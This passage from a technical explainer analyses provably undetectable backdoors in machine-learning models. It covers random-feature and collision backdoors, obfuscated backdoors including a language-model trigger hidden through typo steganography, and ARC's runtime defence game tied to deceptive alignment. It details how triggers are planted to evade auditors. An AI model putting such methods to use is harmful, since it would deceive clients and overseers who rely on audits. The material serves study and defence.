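| 1 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.3 |

With c = 2, the trigger leaves 99% of the input unchanged and is about a fifth as long as a generic adversarial change. Each altered entry changes by about 2, compared with a typical entry size of about 1.

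A smaller trigger also weakens the proof. For c = 2, the proof turns a successful auditor into a program that solves the pancake problem in 100 dimensions, not 10,000. If the problem is easy in 100 dimensions, the proof guarantees nothing. The auditor's task may still be hard, because the auditor doesn't know which 100 coordinates to look at, but the proof doesn't account for this. For scale, ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the US lattice-based standard for exchanging encryption keys, works in 512 dimensions. A key with 512 nonzero entries would need 262,144 inputs at c = 2, more than a 224 × 224 pixel colour image provides.

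The comparison with generic adversarial examples also makes the backdoor look stronger than it is, since Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders who don't know the key can efficiently outdo it. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, even a random fake key flipped 49% of decisions.

### Random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU units. The honest network averages m features of the form ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), with Gaussian gᵢ, and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the data. The dishonest trainer picks a secret direction s of length 1 with few nonzero entries and draws the gᵢ with variance 1 + θ along s instead of 1. The trigger is x + λs, for some strength λ. Since

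⟨gᵢ, x + λs⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + λ⟨gᵢ, s⟩,

the input to each unit now varies more. A ReLU cuts off the negative half, so more variation means a higher average, and the answer becomes +1. The trigger cannot push an answer the other way.

For an input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, the trigger raises it to about 1.74 (if x and s are roughly at right angles). But adding almost any vector of length 3 raises it to about 1.26 without a key, because the average depends almost entirely on the input's length. Tripling every entry of the input would have much the same effect. The proof also needs λ to exceed 1/θ, with θ at most 1, so the trigger is always longer than the input. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise this version. It shows that the method works with another kind of unit and another hardness assumption, but it achieves very little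 as an attack.

The assumption concerns sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of finding a direction with few nonzero entries along which data vary unusually. In the detection version, the task is to decide whether such a direction exists. Whether this is hard depends on the parameters, and Goldwasser and colleagues allow too wide a range. They let θ be any constant, m be proportional to d, and s have d^α nonzero entries with α below 1/2.

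If d = m = 10,000, θ = 1 and s is spread evenly over 10 coordinates, each of those coordinates has variance 1.1. An estimate of that variance from 10,000 vectors is typically off by about 0.014, so an auditor can find all ten just by computing the variance of each coordinate. If s is spread over 100 coordinates, each has variance 1.01, and the difference from 1 is too small for this test to detect.

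*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption only for θ far below K√(log d / m), where K is the number of nonzero entries. This bound is about 0.3 when K is 10 and 3 when K is 100. If α is below 1/2 and m is proportional to d, the bound falls towards zero as d grows, so θ has to shrink and the trigger has to get longer.

Such limits depend on the belief that sparse PCA is hard, which rests on the assumed hardness of the planted clique problem. This problem starts with a random graph of n points, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2. A planted clique is added by choosing K points at random and joining all of them to one another. The task is to tell a graph with a planted clique from one without. The largest clique in an ordinary random graph of this kind has only about 2 log₂ n points, so trying all combinations can in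 principle detect a slightly larger planted one. But no known polynomial-time algorithm works when K is much smaller than √n. For n = 10,000, 2 log₂ n is about 27 and √n is 100.

Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, found faster algorithms for cliques as small as a third of √n, and for smaller fractions if given more time. They know of none that works once the clique size K grows more slowly than √n. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) describes how a good test for sparse directions would solve hard cases of planted clique. Brennan (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, gives a reduction for the extra-variance form of sparse PCA used in the backdoor.

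This support is weaker than the cosine backdoor's. Planted clique is a problem about random graphs, and the case for its hardness is mostly that particular families of algorithms fail at it. One such family is low-degree tests, which compute polynomials of limited degree in the graph's edges. Many researchers took the failure of these tests as a sign that no efficient algorithm would succeed. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the general form of this idea by constructing random graphs that every such test misses but a simple matrix calculation detects in time proportional to the size of the graph. This doesn't solve planted clique, but it weakens one argument for its hardness. The lattice reduction behind the cosine backdoor doesn't use that argument.

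### What the trainer changes, and what limits the attack

In both constructions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm, and fits the output weights or the threshold honestly. The finished network has no extra units and no rule that checks for a trigger. The backdoored model would pass even if the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data, unless the client also had a guarantee about where the random numbers came from.

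The constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights follow a known random distribution. Choudhary and colleagues extend the sparse PCA idea to pre-trained image classifiers, but they must first add random noise to the weights to create such a distribution.

The backdoor also requires the first layer to keep the random weights the trainer drew. Most neural networks start from random weights, but training then updates all of them. If training moves a vector gᵢ by Δ, its inner product with the key moves by ⟨Δ, k⟩. With a key of length 20, a move of 0.0125 in the key's direction shifts the inner product by 0.25, and that feature no longer flips. This move is tiny compared with the length of gᵢ, which is about 100 when d = 10,000. Nothing in ordinary training specifically pushes the weights in that direction, so the backdoor might survive some of it, but Goldwasser and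 colleagues leave this open and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

Like the checksum backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to steal. The trigger is the same vector for every input, so a customer can get the key by taking the difference between an application before and after "profile cleaning." The customer could then give the key to the bank, which could test it by computing ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for the vectors in its own copy of the model. In an honest network, the chance that these inner products all land within 0.001 of a half-integer for ten given vectors is about 10^(−27). Even without an informer, as Collins and colleagues point out, the bank might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated applications. The proof of undetectability doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the model and not the records of its inputs.

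## Proofs that hold against unlimited computation

An auditor with unlimited time can find the cosine backdoor because its layered vectors are statistically far from Gaussian ones. Bogdanov and colleagues hide a secret in random numbers that stay statistically close to Gaussian, so even an auditor with unlimited time has little chance of detecting it. Their backdoor also gives the key holder a different kind of control than the cosine backdoor does.

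### Collisions instead of flips

With this backdoor, a large change in the input can leave the output almost the same, whereas the earlier backdoors turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. Bogdanov and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example. Suppose a system turns photographs of faces into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and declares a match when two lists are close. Someone who can change a photograph a lot without moving its embedding may be able to get a false match.

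Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The inputs are lists of n whole numbers. The backdoor key is a list z in which every entry is +1 or −1, and for every input x, x + z collides with x.

The change can be small. In an image with 256 brightness levels, adding z moves every pixel by one level. Nobody would notice, and a good model should treat the two images alike anyway. The key holder can instead add a multiple kz, which raises the limit on the difference in outputs by a factor of k. Bogdanov and colleagues did this when they tried the backdoor on pictures of clothing. Even so, the key holder can only move an input along one direction. They can't make a chosen photo of one person collide with a chosen photo of another, or turn a refused loan into an approved one.

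### What kind of network this needs

The network has the form F(x) = g(Ax), where A is an m × n matrix and g is all the later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues impose three constraints.

The first is that the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers that training never changes, and that m is smaller than n, so the layer compresses its input. Most networks train their first layer, but fixed random layers like this are a standard way to shrink data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that a random projection roughly preserves the lengths of any fixed set of vectors, as long as m is large enough compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other compressing matrices would also work, but have not proved it.

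The second constraint is that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some positive numbers a and b,

a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖  for all u and v.

The upper limit ensures that a collision in the first layer remains a collision at the output. The lower limit means that an outsider who finds a collision in the whole network has also found one in the first layer, which the proof shows is infeasible.

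Ordinary ReLUs violate the lower limit because they send all negative numbers to zero. The construction therefore uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor α (0.01 by default in PyTorch). Each later weight matrix must also stretch all directions by similar amounts. The ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, called the condition number, must not exceed some γ.

Researchers sometimes enforce an upper limit on stretching to make networks more robust. The lower limit is much more restrictive, because it forbids any later layer from having fewer outputs than inputs. This rules out most classifiers, including one that compresses a loan application to 100 numbers and then to a single decision. Collisions are useless anyway for a model that answers only "approve" or "refuse", since any two approved applications collide. The theorem suits models that produce embeddings.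 Only the key's exclusive power depends on the lower limit. The backdoor is equally hard to detect whatever the later layers are, because both trainers process A in the same way and no processing can increase the statistical distance.

The third constraint is that inputs are whole numbers between −B and B. If they could be any real numbers, anyone could find a perfect collision by solving Ax = 0, which has more unknowns than equations. The bound is needed because one could otherwise multiply a real solution by a huge number and round it. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem becomes hard when the entries are both whole and bounded.

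Digital images and text already meet this constraint, but the trigger can break it. A pure black pixel cannot be lowered by 1, and a yes/no field coded as 0 or 1 can change in only one direction. A bank that rejected invalid entries would block many triggers without recognizing them.

### Planting the vector

The dishonest trainer builds A around the key:

1. Pick each entry of z at random from +1 and −1.
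2. For each row, draw a number bᵢ from a normal distribution with variance n, keeping only values no larger than κ√n in size, for some tiny κ.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector g and correct it so that its inner product with z is exactly bᵢ:

aᵢ = g + ((bᵢ − ⟨g, z⟩)/n) · z.

The correction changes each entry by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n = 10,000. All other training is honest. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and no entry of Az exceeds κ√n, the first layer gives almost the same output for x + z as for x.

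How small κ can be depends on how many such vectors an honest matrix already contains. A given sign vector (a list of +1s and −1s) passes the test for one random row with probability of about 0.8κ. There are 2^n sign vectors and m rows, so an honest matrix contains on average about

2^n · (0.8κ)^m

vectors as good as the planted one. With κ = 2 · 2^(−n/m), this is 1.6^m. For m = 100 it comes to more than 10^20, so a backdoored matrix is not unusual in having one.

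The procedure does slightly favour matrices that contain many such vectors. If N(A) is their number and E[N] its average over Gaussian matrices, the procedure produces A with the Gaussian probability density multiplied by N(A)/E[N]. The statistical distance is therefore

Δ = ½ · E| N(A)/E[N] − 1 |,

and the backdoor is well hidden if N(A) varies little from one matrix to the next. In standard cryptographic constructions, algebraic symmetry keeps the corresponding count constant or nearly so. Here the arithmetic uses real numbers, and Ax and Ay are correlated whenever x and y are not at right angles. Bogdanov and colleagues computed the average of N² and found that N(A) typically varies by a fraction of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Most of the variation comes from pairs of vectors nearly at right angles, which are barely correlated but extremely numerous.

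### How strong and how well hidden

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the key is worth. They define backdoor strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference between x + z and x).

The ratio compares the outsider's best case with the key holder's worst, because the outsider may choose any pair of inputs while the key must work for every x. A key with a strength of 1 or less gives its holder no advantage by this measure.

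Their Theorem 7 covers networks of d layers in which m grows at least as fast as some power of n, but more slowly than n itself. Every efficient training procedure that meets the constraints has a backdoored version with

Δ = Õ( √(m/n) ),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. If standard lattice problems are hard, the backdoor also has

strength = Ω( α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)) )

for every constant ε > 0, where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor".

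For n = 10,000, m = 100, α = 0.01 and ε = 1/2, ignoring the unknown constant, the guaranteed strength is:

| Layers | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^22 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 10^16 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 1,300,000 | 2,500 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.0003 |

Each extra layer divides the guarantee by at least 100 because the proof allows for the worst distortion in every layer, though real networks probably distort less. Bogdanov and colleagues give an example with m = √n, d = n^(1/4) and γ as large as 2^(n^(1/5)), in which the strength still grows exponentially in √n. At n = 10,000 this would allow ten layers with γ = 79, but the formula then gives a strength of about 10^(−11), so the example only works for much larger inputs.

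The detection bound √(m/n) is 0.1 at these sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to the limit by adding up the squares of all the entries of A. Each backdoored row has almost no component along z, so its squared length averages about n − 1 instead of n. The total averages about 999,900 instead of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. An auditor using this test has an advantage of roughly 0.03, which means answering correctly 51.4% of the time.

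This advantage is small but not negligible, and it grows as the auditor tests more models. If an auditor applied the test to 1,000 models from one trainer, either all honest or each with its own planted matrix, the auditor would correctly tell which about 87% of the time. The trainer can reduce the risk of detection by making m smaller. This also strengthens the backdoor, but it leaves fewer numbers to describe each input, so the model may become less accurate.

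By the same measure, the white-box backdoor of 2022 based on continuous LWE has a strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. (For that backdoor, stronger means a smaller change to the input that still flips the decision.)

By a rough calculation, with 10,000 inputs and output weights of length 1, the score typically has a slope of about 440 in its steepest direction, which anyone with the weights can compute. A step of about 0.005 in that direction changes a score of 1 to −1. The sparse key from the earlier example has length 20, several thousand times as long. Trained models can have larger scores, but probably not large enough to close that gap. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the key adds little to what an ordinary attacker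 can do.

### Finding a collision without the key

With a single row, finding a collision for A amounts to splitting n random numbers into two groups whose sums are nearly equal. The best split typically leaves a difference of around 2^(−n), but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Karmarkar and Karp's 1982 method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. It reduces the difference between the sums only to about 2^(−c·log² n), for some constant c.

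More rows make the problem harder, since the same split has to balance all of them at once. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, a random sign vector gives entries of Ax around 100 in size. A better method goes through the columns of A one at a time, adding or subtracting each to keep the running total short. This reduces the entries to around 10, compared with around 10^(−28) for the planted vector.

A cleverer algorithm might do better, but Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that it cannot come close unless lattice problems are easy. Take any lattice in m dimensions, and let L be the matrix whose columns are its basis vectors. A collision finder can be used to shorten them:

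1. Draw n Gaussian points, spread widely enough to blur out the lattice, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
2. Express the points in lattice coordinates and keep only the fractional parts, A = L⁻¹U (mod 1). The result looks uniformly random, whatever the lattice was.
3. Run the collision finder on A to get a sign vector x for which Ax = e is tiny.
4. Compute Ux − Le.

A and L⁻¹U differ only by whole numbers, so L⁻¹Ux − e is a list of whole numbers and Ux − Le is a lattice point. This point is also short, because Ux has moderate length and e is tiny. Repeating this yields shorter and shorter lattice vectors. This sketch uses uniform matrices, and the full proof handles Gaussian ones. Unlike the original proof for continuous LWE, this proof does not need a quantum computer.

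The 2025 work on random projections extends the result to integers between −B and B. Together, the two papers imply that no efficient algorithm can get all the entries of Ax below 1/m^ε, for any constant ε > 0. At m = 100, the known method achieves around 10, while the proof rules out only values below 1.

But the lattice in the proof has only m dimensions, and existing software can find short vectors in 100 dimensions, so the proof gives little assurance at these sizes. Larger inputs allow a larger m. For a 224 × 224 colour image, with m = 512 and ten layers, the formula gives a strength of about 10^63 when γ = 1, and √(m/n) is about 0.06.

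Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to find collisions in small matrices, with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. Their planted vectors beat the best of three simple methods by a factor of 200 to 400 million. But they set κ far below what statistical undetectability allows. With 10 rows, a matrix without a planted vector would contain fewer than 10^(−60) such vectors on average, so an auditor with unlimited time could search for one and treat it as proof of planting. They think efficient auditors would still miss it, but they have not proved it.

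### Collisions that nobody planted

When κ is large enough for the statistical guarantee to hold, honestly trained networks almost certainly contain such vectors too, because there are so many sign vectors and so few output dimensions that some map close to zero. If lattice problems are hard, nobody can find these vectors efficiently, including the honest trainer. The dishonest trainer has one to use as a key only because they chose it first and built the matrix around it.

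The backdoor therefore gives one party knowledge of a flaw that all honest networks also have. Even if an auditor managed to find a colliding vector, it would provide almost no evidence about whether the trainer had cheated.

*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* uses the same property to build hash functions that compress data while roughly preserving distances, even when an efficient attacker knows the function and chooses the inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use z to prove authorship of a model. A verifier would only need to run the model on z and on the all-zero input and compare the outputs. Revealing z lets others reuse the proof, so proving authorship more than once would require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

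### If lattice problems turn out to be easier

An efficient algorithm for general lattices would affect the two white-box backdoors differently. The cosine backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability, and an auditor could probably recover the key from the weights. The statistical backdoor would stay just as hidden, because its proof of undetectability uses no hardness assumption. But *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) names LWE as the assumption behind the key holder's exclusive power to produce collisions, so anyone could then produce them, in honest networks as well as backdoored ones. This might be worse for the client than a backdoor that only one company could use.

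The results of late 2026 don't provide such an algorithm. Anthropic's quantum attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, as CIRG explains, and the lattices behind both backdoors don't have that structure.

A separate line of attack builds on OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that some standard logic puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses the refutation to attack structured LWE in slightly less than exponential time. It also extends the method to unstructured LWE and general lattices, so this work is relevant to the problems behind the backdoors.

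But Theorem 7 assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and these attacks still take far longer than polynomial time. They are also impractical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms their December findings affect. They say that the findings leave the US post-quantum standards intact and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Two of those standards rely on module lattices, a special case of general lattices, so a practical attack on general lattices would threaten them too. The undisclosed weaknesses are therefore unlikely to affect either white-box backdoor. They could affect a black-box backdoor that uses one of today's signature schemes, such as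 Ed25519, if that scheme is among those affected.

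## Proofs about obfuscated models and catching a trigger when it arrives

The white-box backdoors described so far need a layer of untrained random numbers, which most networks don't have. Obfuscation might hide a backdoor in any network. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing the function it computes. A trainer could add a signature verifier to a finished model, obfuscate the result, and hope that nobody who reads the weights will recognise the verifier. Whether this works depends on what the obfuscator guarantees.

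### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Ideally, white-box access to an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn from black-box access, that is, by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the workable weaker notion that their result did not rule out.

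iO applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates. It is an efficient randomised procedure with two properties:

- iO(C) computes the same function as C, for every circuit C.
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient program can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than a negligible advantage.

This would be easy with unlimited time. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, the obfuscator could list all circuits with the same size and function as its input, then output the first in alphabetical order. It would return the same circuit for C₀ and C₁, so nobody could tell which one it had been given. Doing something similar in polynomial time is hard.

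Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their signature backdoor, but concluded that iO's guarantees are too weak to make it white-box undetectable. Ordinary training doesn't produce obfuscated networks, so the obfuscation itself would reveal that the model had been altered. Also, the guarantee covers only circuits that give the same output on every input, while a backdoored model differs from the original on every triggered input.

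### Obfuscating the honest models too

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues get around both problems in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They first change what counts as honest training. The honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit C, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest company does the same, but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

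The backdoor uses the least significant bits of the input, which hold a string u and a signature σ. The trainer picks a secret seed s of λ random bits and computes G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches λ bits to 2λ. The altered circuit is

C̃(x) = the trainer's chosen answer, if G(u) = G(s) and σ is a valid signature of the rest of x,
C̃(x) = C(x), otherwise.

The circuit contains G(s) but not s. To activate the backdoor, the trainer writes s and a fresh signature into the low bits. The signature only makes the backdoor non-replicable, and the proof of undetectability doesn't depend on it.

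That proof uses an intermediate circuit C_r, which is C̃ with G(s) replaced by a truly random string r of 2λ bits. No efficient auditor can notice the replacement, even after obfuscation, because doing so would break G. G has at most 2^λ possible outputs, so the chance that r is one of them is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 × 10^(−39) for λ = 128. If r isn't an output of G, no string u can satisfy the condition, so C_r computes the same function as C, and iO guarantees that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. This is called a hybrid argument, and it works because if no efficient program can tell neighbouring distributions in a short chain apart, none can tell the two ends apart.

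The two circuits must also be the same size for iO to hide the difference, so the honest company has to pad its circuit with idle gates until it is as large as a backdoored one.

Bogdanov and colleagues' objection that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits is serious. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, because a readable model can expose trade secrets and training data. They compare it to Microsoft distributing Office without its source code. But a bank that wants to audit its loan model has just as good a reason to refuse an obfuscated one. If the bank accepts it, the theorem implies that the bank can no longer rule out a backdoor by reading the weights, whatever kind of network is inside.

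### Hiding the trigger in a prompt

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues rely on steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, because a text prompt has no least significant bits to change. They assume one function that rewrites a prompt to carry a secret string of bits and another that recovers the string from the rewritten prompt. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and the same word with a common typo stands for 1.

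The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The delivered model recovers the hidden string u from every prompt, then runs the malicious model if G(u) = G(s) and the honest one otherwise. The proof is the same as before. Converting the model to a circuit is simpler than for images because text already consists of discrete symbols.

This version has no signatures, so anyone who obtains one triggered prompt and knows the code can recover s and reuse it. At one bit per word, encoding a 128-bit seed takes 128 words that each have a suitable typo, and about 64 of them would be misspelled. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a steganographic function exists and don't construct one that would pass unnoticed. This version also needs much more padding, since an honest model would have to be as large as one that contains a second language model.

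### How far obfuscation is from practice

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from well-studied hardness assumptions, but nobody can run it on anything like a neural network.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still describe iO as far from practical in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026. They speed up one step of running an obfuscated program by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, and estimate that this step then takes less than 10^(−31)% of the total running time. Even if that step took only a nanosecond, running the program once would take more than 10^16 years.

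PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make obfuscation practical, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits. It describes this as the first practical iO for programs too large to replace with a lookup table, a published list of all their outputs. By comparison, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 24,576 bits.

The security of iO is also less certain than that of the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that a quantum computer could break the constructions that rest on well-founded assumptions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it is an open question whether any form of iO can resist quantum computers. All the current lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

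A trainer could use an ordinary code-scrambling tool instead, as Kalavasis and colleagues suggest. This might fool auditors in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

### A game about a single input

Triggers can be easy to catch even when a backdoored model is impossible to tell from one without a backdoor. A bank may therefore only need to recognise a trigger when one arrives. With the obfuscated loan model, for example, the bank could run every application a second time with the low bits scrambled, which would destroy the seed and the signature. It could then set aside any application for which the answer changed. Similarly, a spelling checker would erase a message written in typos.

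Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied the general limits of such runtime detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was interested in the question partly because of an analogy with AI systems that behave well only during training. The paper defines a game between an attacker and a defender who both know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

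1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

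The defender should accept the first pair and reject the second. It has white-box access to the function, and can draw any number of further inputs from D and see how the function labels them. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins whenever it receives f*. A defender that guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

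### Why the trigger must be random

The order of the moves matters a great deal. Suppose F consists of indicator functions, each of which answers 1 on a single input of n bits and 0 on all others, and that D is uniform. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could choose

f = the function that answers 1 only at x*,
f* = the function that answers 1 only at some other random point.

These functions differ on only two of the 2^n inputs. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender gets a function with a random special point and an input that is almost certainly not that point. The two cases look the same, so no defender can do better than guessing, even with unlimited time. In effect, the attacker started with a function that already had a backdoor at x* and removed it.

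In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger x* is chosen. f then almost certainly outputs 0 at x*, and the only function in F that outputs 1 there is the one whose special point is x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1 and will almost never be wrong.

Letting the attacker choose the trigger would cause the same problem. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input where they differ as the trigger. Either function could then equally be the original or the backdoored version.

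This assumption also limits how far the results apply to the earlier backdoors. A signed loan application is not a random draw from the bank's applications, because honest customers almost never submit a valid signature. A method that wins this game might also catch signed applications, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### What an unlimited defender can do

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. F shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in F produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters. For indicator functions it is 1, because no indicator function outputs 1 on two different points. For straight lines that divide a plane into two sides it is 3, because lines can label the three corners of a triangle in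 all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if F has VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) ),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". An unlimited defender therefore wins almost always if ε is small compared with 1/d.

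The defender predicts what the original function would have answered. It draws some inputs from D, labels them with the function it was given, and uses only these examples to predict the answer at the input it is checking. This amounts to distillation, since the defender learns a new function from the given function's answers. It repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

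This works because the examples rarely include an input where f and f* differ. When they include none, f and f* give the same labels, so the method predicts f. A 1994 result by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth shows how to predict from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. More examples make the prediction more accurate but are also more likely to include an input where f and f* differ. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including one to at most 1/5 in each round.

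If the defender has the honest pair, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 2d/m, because at least half of the predictions must fail at once. If it has the backdoored pair, either bad examples spoil at least a quarter of the rounds or at least a quarter of the predictions fail for other reasons. The probability of the first is at most e^(−r/200) after r rounds, and that of the second at most 4d/m. Since each pair comes up half the time, the defender wins with probability of at least

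1 − 3d/m − ½e^(−r/200).

With enough rounds the last term vanishes, which leaves more than 1 − 15dε.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−7), this is

1 − 15 × 1,000 × 10^(−7) = 0.9985,

so the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. Each round uses two million examples, and 4,000 rounds are enough to make the last term about 10^(−9). The attacker can't be beaten much more often than this. If it concentrates D on a shattered set, it can hold any defender to

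1 − ½(d − 1)ε ≈ 99.995%.

At ε = 10^(−4), however, the formula gives a negative number, so the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d), which is about 3 × 10^(−5) here and about 3 × 10^(−11) for a class with a VC dimension of one billion.

The defender doesn't have to learn a new function from scratch. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that samples a function h from F at random, with probability proportional to

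P(h) · e^(−m·dist(h, f′)),

where f′ is the given function, P is a fixed starting distribution, and dist is the fraction of inputs on which two functions differ. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree at the given input. Replacing f by f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so a backdoor has little influence on the sample. With a suitable P and m = 1/ε, this method needs only one draw and is weaker than voting only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think methods of this kind are more promising for real backdoors, because a defender could approximate the draw by slightly varying the model's weights.

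### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't give a usable detector. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for every δ, a defender that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. The attacker has to keep ε small, because otherwise even a defender with unlimited computing time could lose.

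Any class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but uses the PAC learner to make each prediction. It asks the learner for a hypothesis with an error rate of at most δ/12 and allows it to fail with probability at most δ/12, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs a polynomial number of examples, and if ε is small enough, there is little risk that they include a bad one. Slightly more than 200 · ln(1/δ) rounds of voting are enough, which is 922 rounds for δ = 1%.

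The converse is false, at least if the functions may consult a huge table of random bits. Take a class of 2^n completely random functions. Nobody can learn one from a reasonable number of samples. But any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* to choose and the defender wins by always accepting. The class can also include functions with one explicit exception, since the defender can check whether the given input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, and conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give an example that doesn't need the table.

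### Why no efficient method defends all circuits

Obfuscation lets the attacker win against every efficient defender if F contains all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The proof needs iO and a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose owner can turn the key K into a punctured key for a chosen input x*. The punctured key gives the right value everywhere except at x*, where the true value looks like a random bit to anyone who has only that key. One-way functions are enough to build such functions.

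Let C_K be a circuit that computes a function of this kind with one output bit. The attacker chooses the uniform distribution for D and sets f = iO(C_K) for a random key K. After seeing x*, the attacker builds a circuit with the wrong answer, 1 − C_K(x*), hard-coded for x* and uses the punctured key for all other inputs. Obfuscating this circuit gives f*, which differs from f only on x*, so ε = 2^(−n).

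To show that the defender can't tell the two cases apart, consider a third function, g. The attacker would build g in the same way as f*, but with the right answer C_K(x*) written in. The proof then goes from the honest pair to the backdoored one:

1. (f, x) and (f, x*) have exactly the same distribution, because both inputs are uniformly random and independent of f.
2. (f, x*) and (g, x*) are indistinguishable by the guarantee of iO, because f and g compute the same function. (The attacker pads the circuits to the same size first.)
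3. (g, x*) and (f*, x*) differ only in the bit written in for x*. Telling them apart would mean telling the true value at x* from a random bit with only the punctured key, which no efficient program can do.

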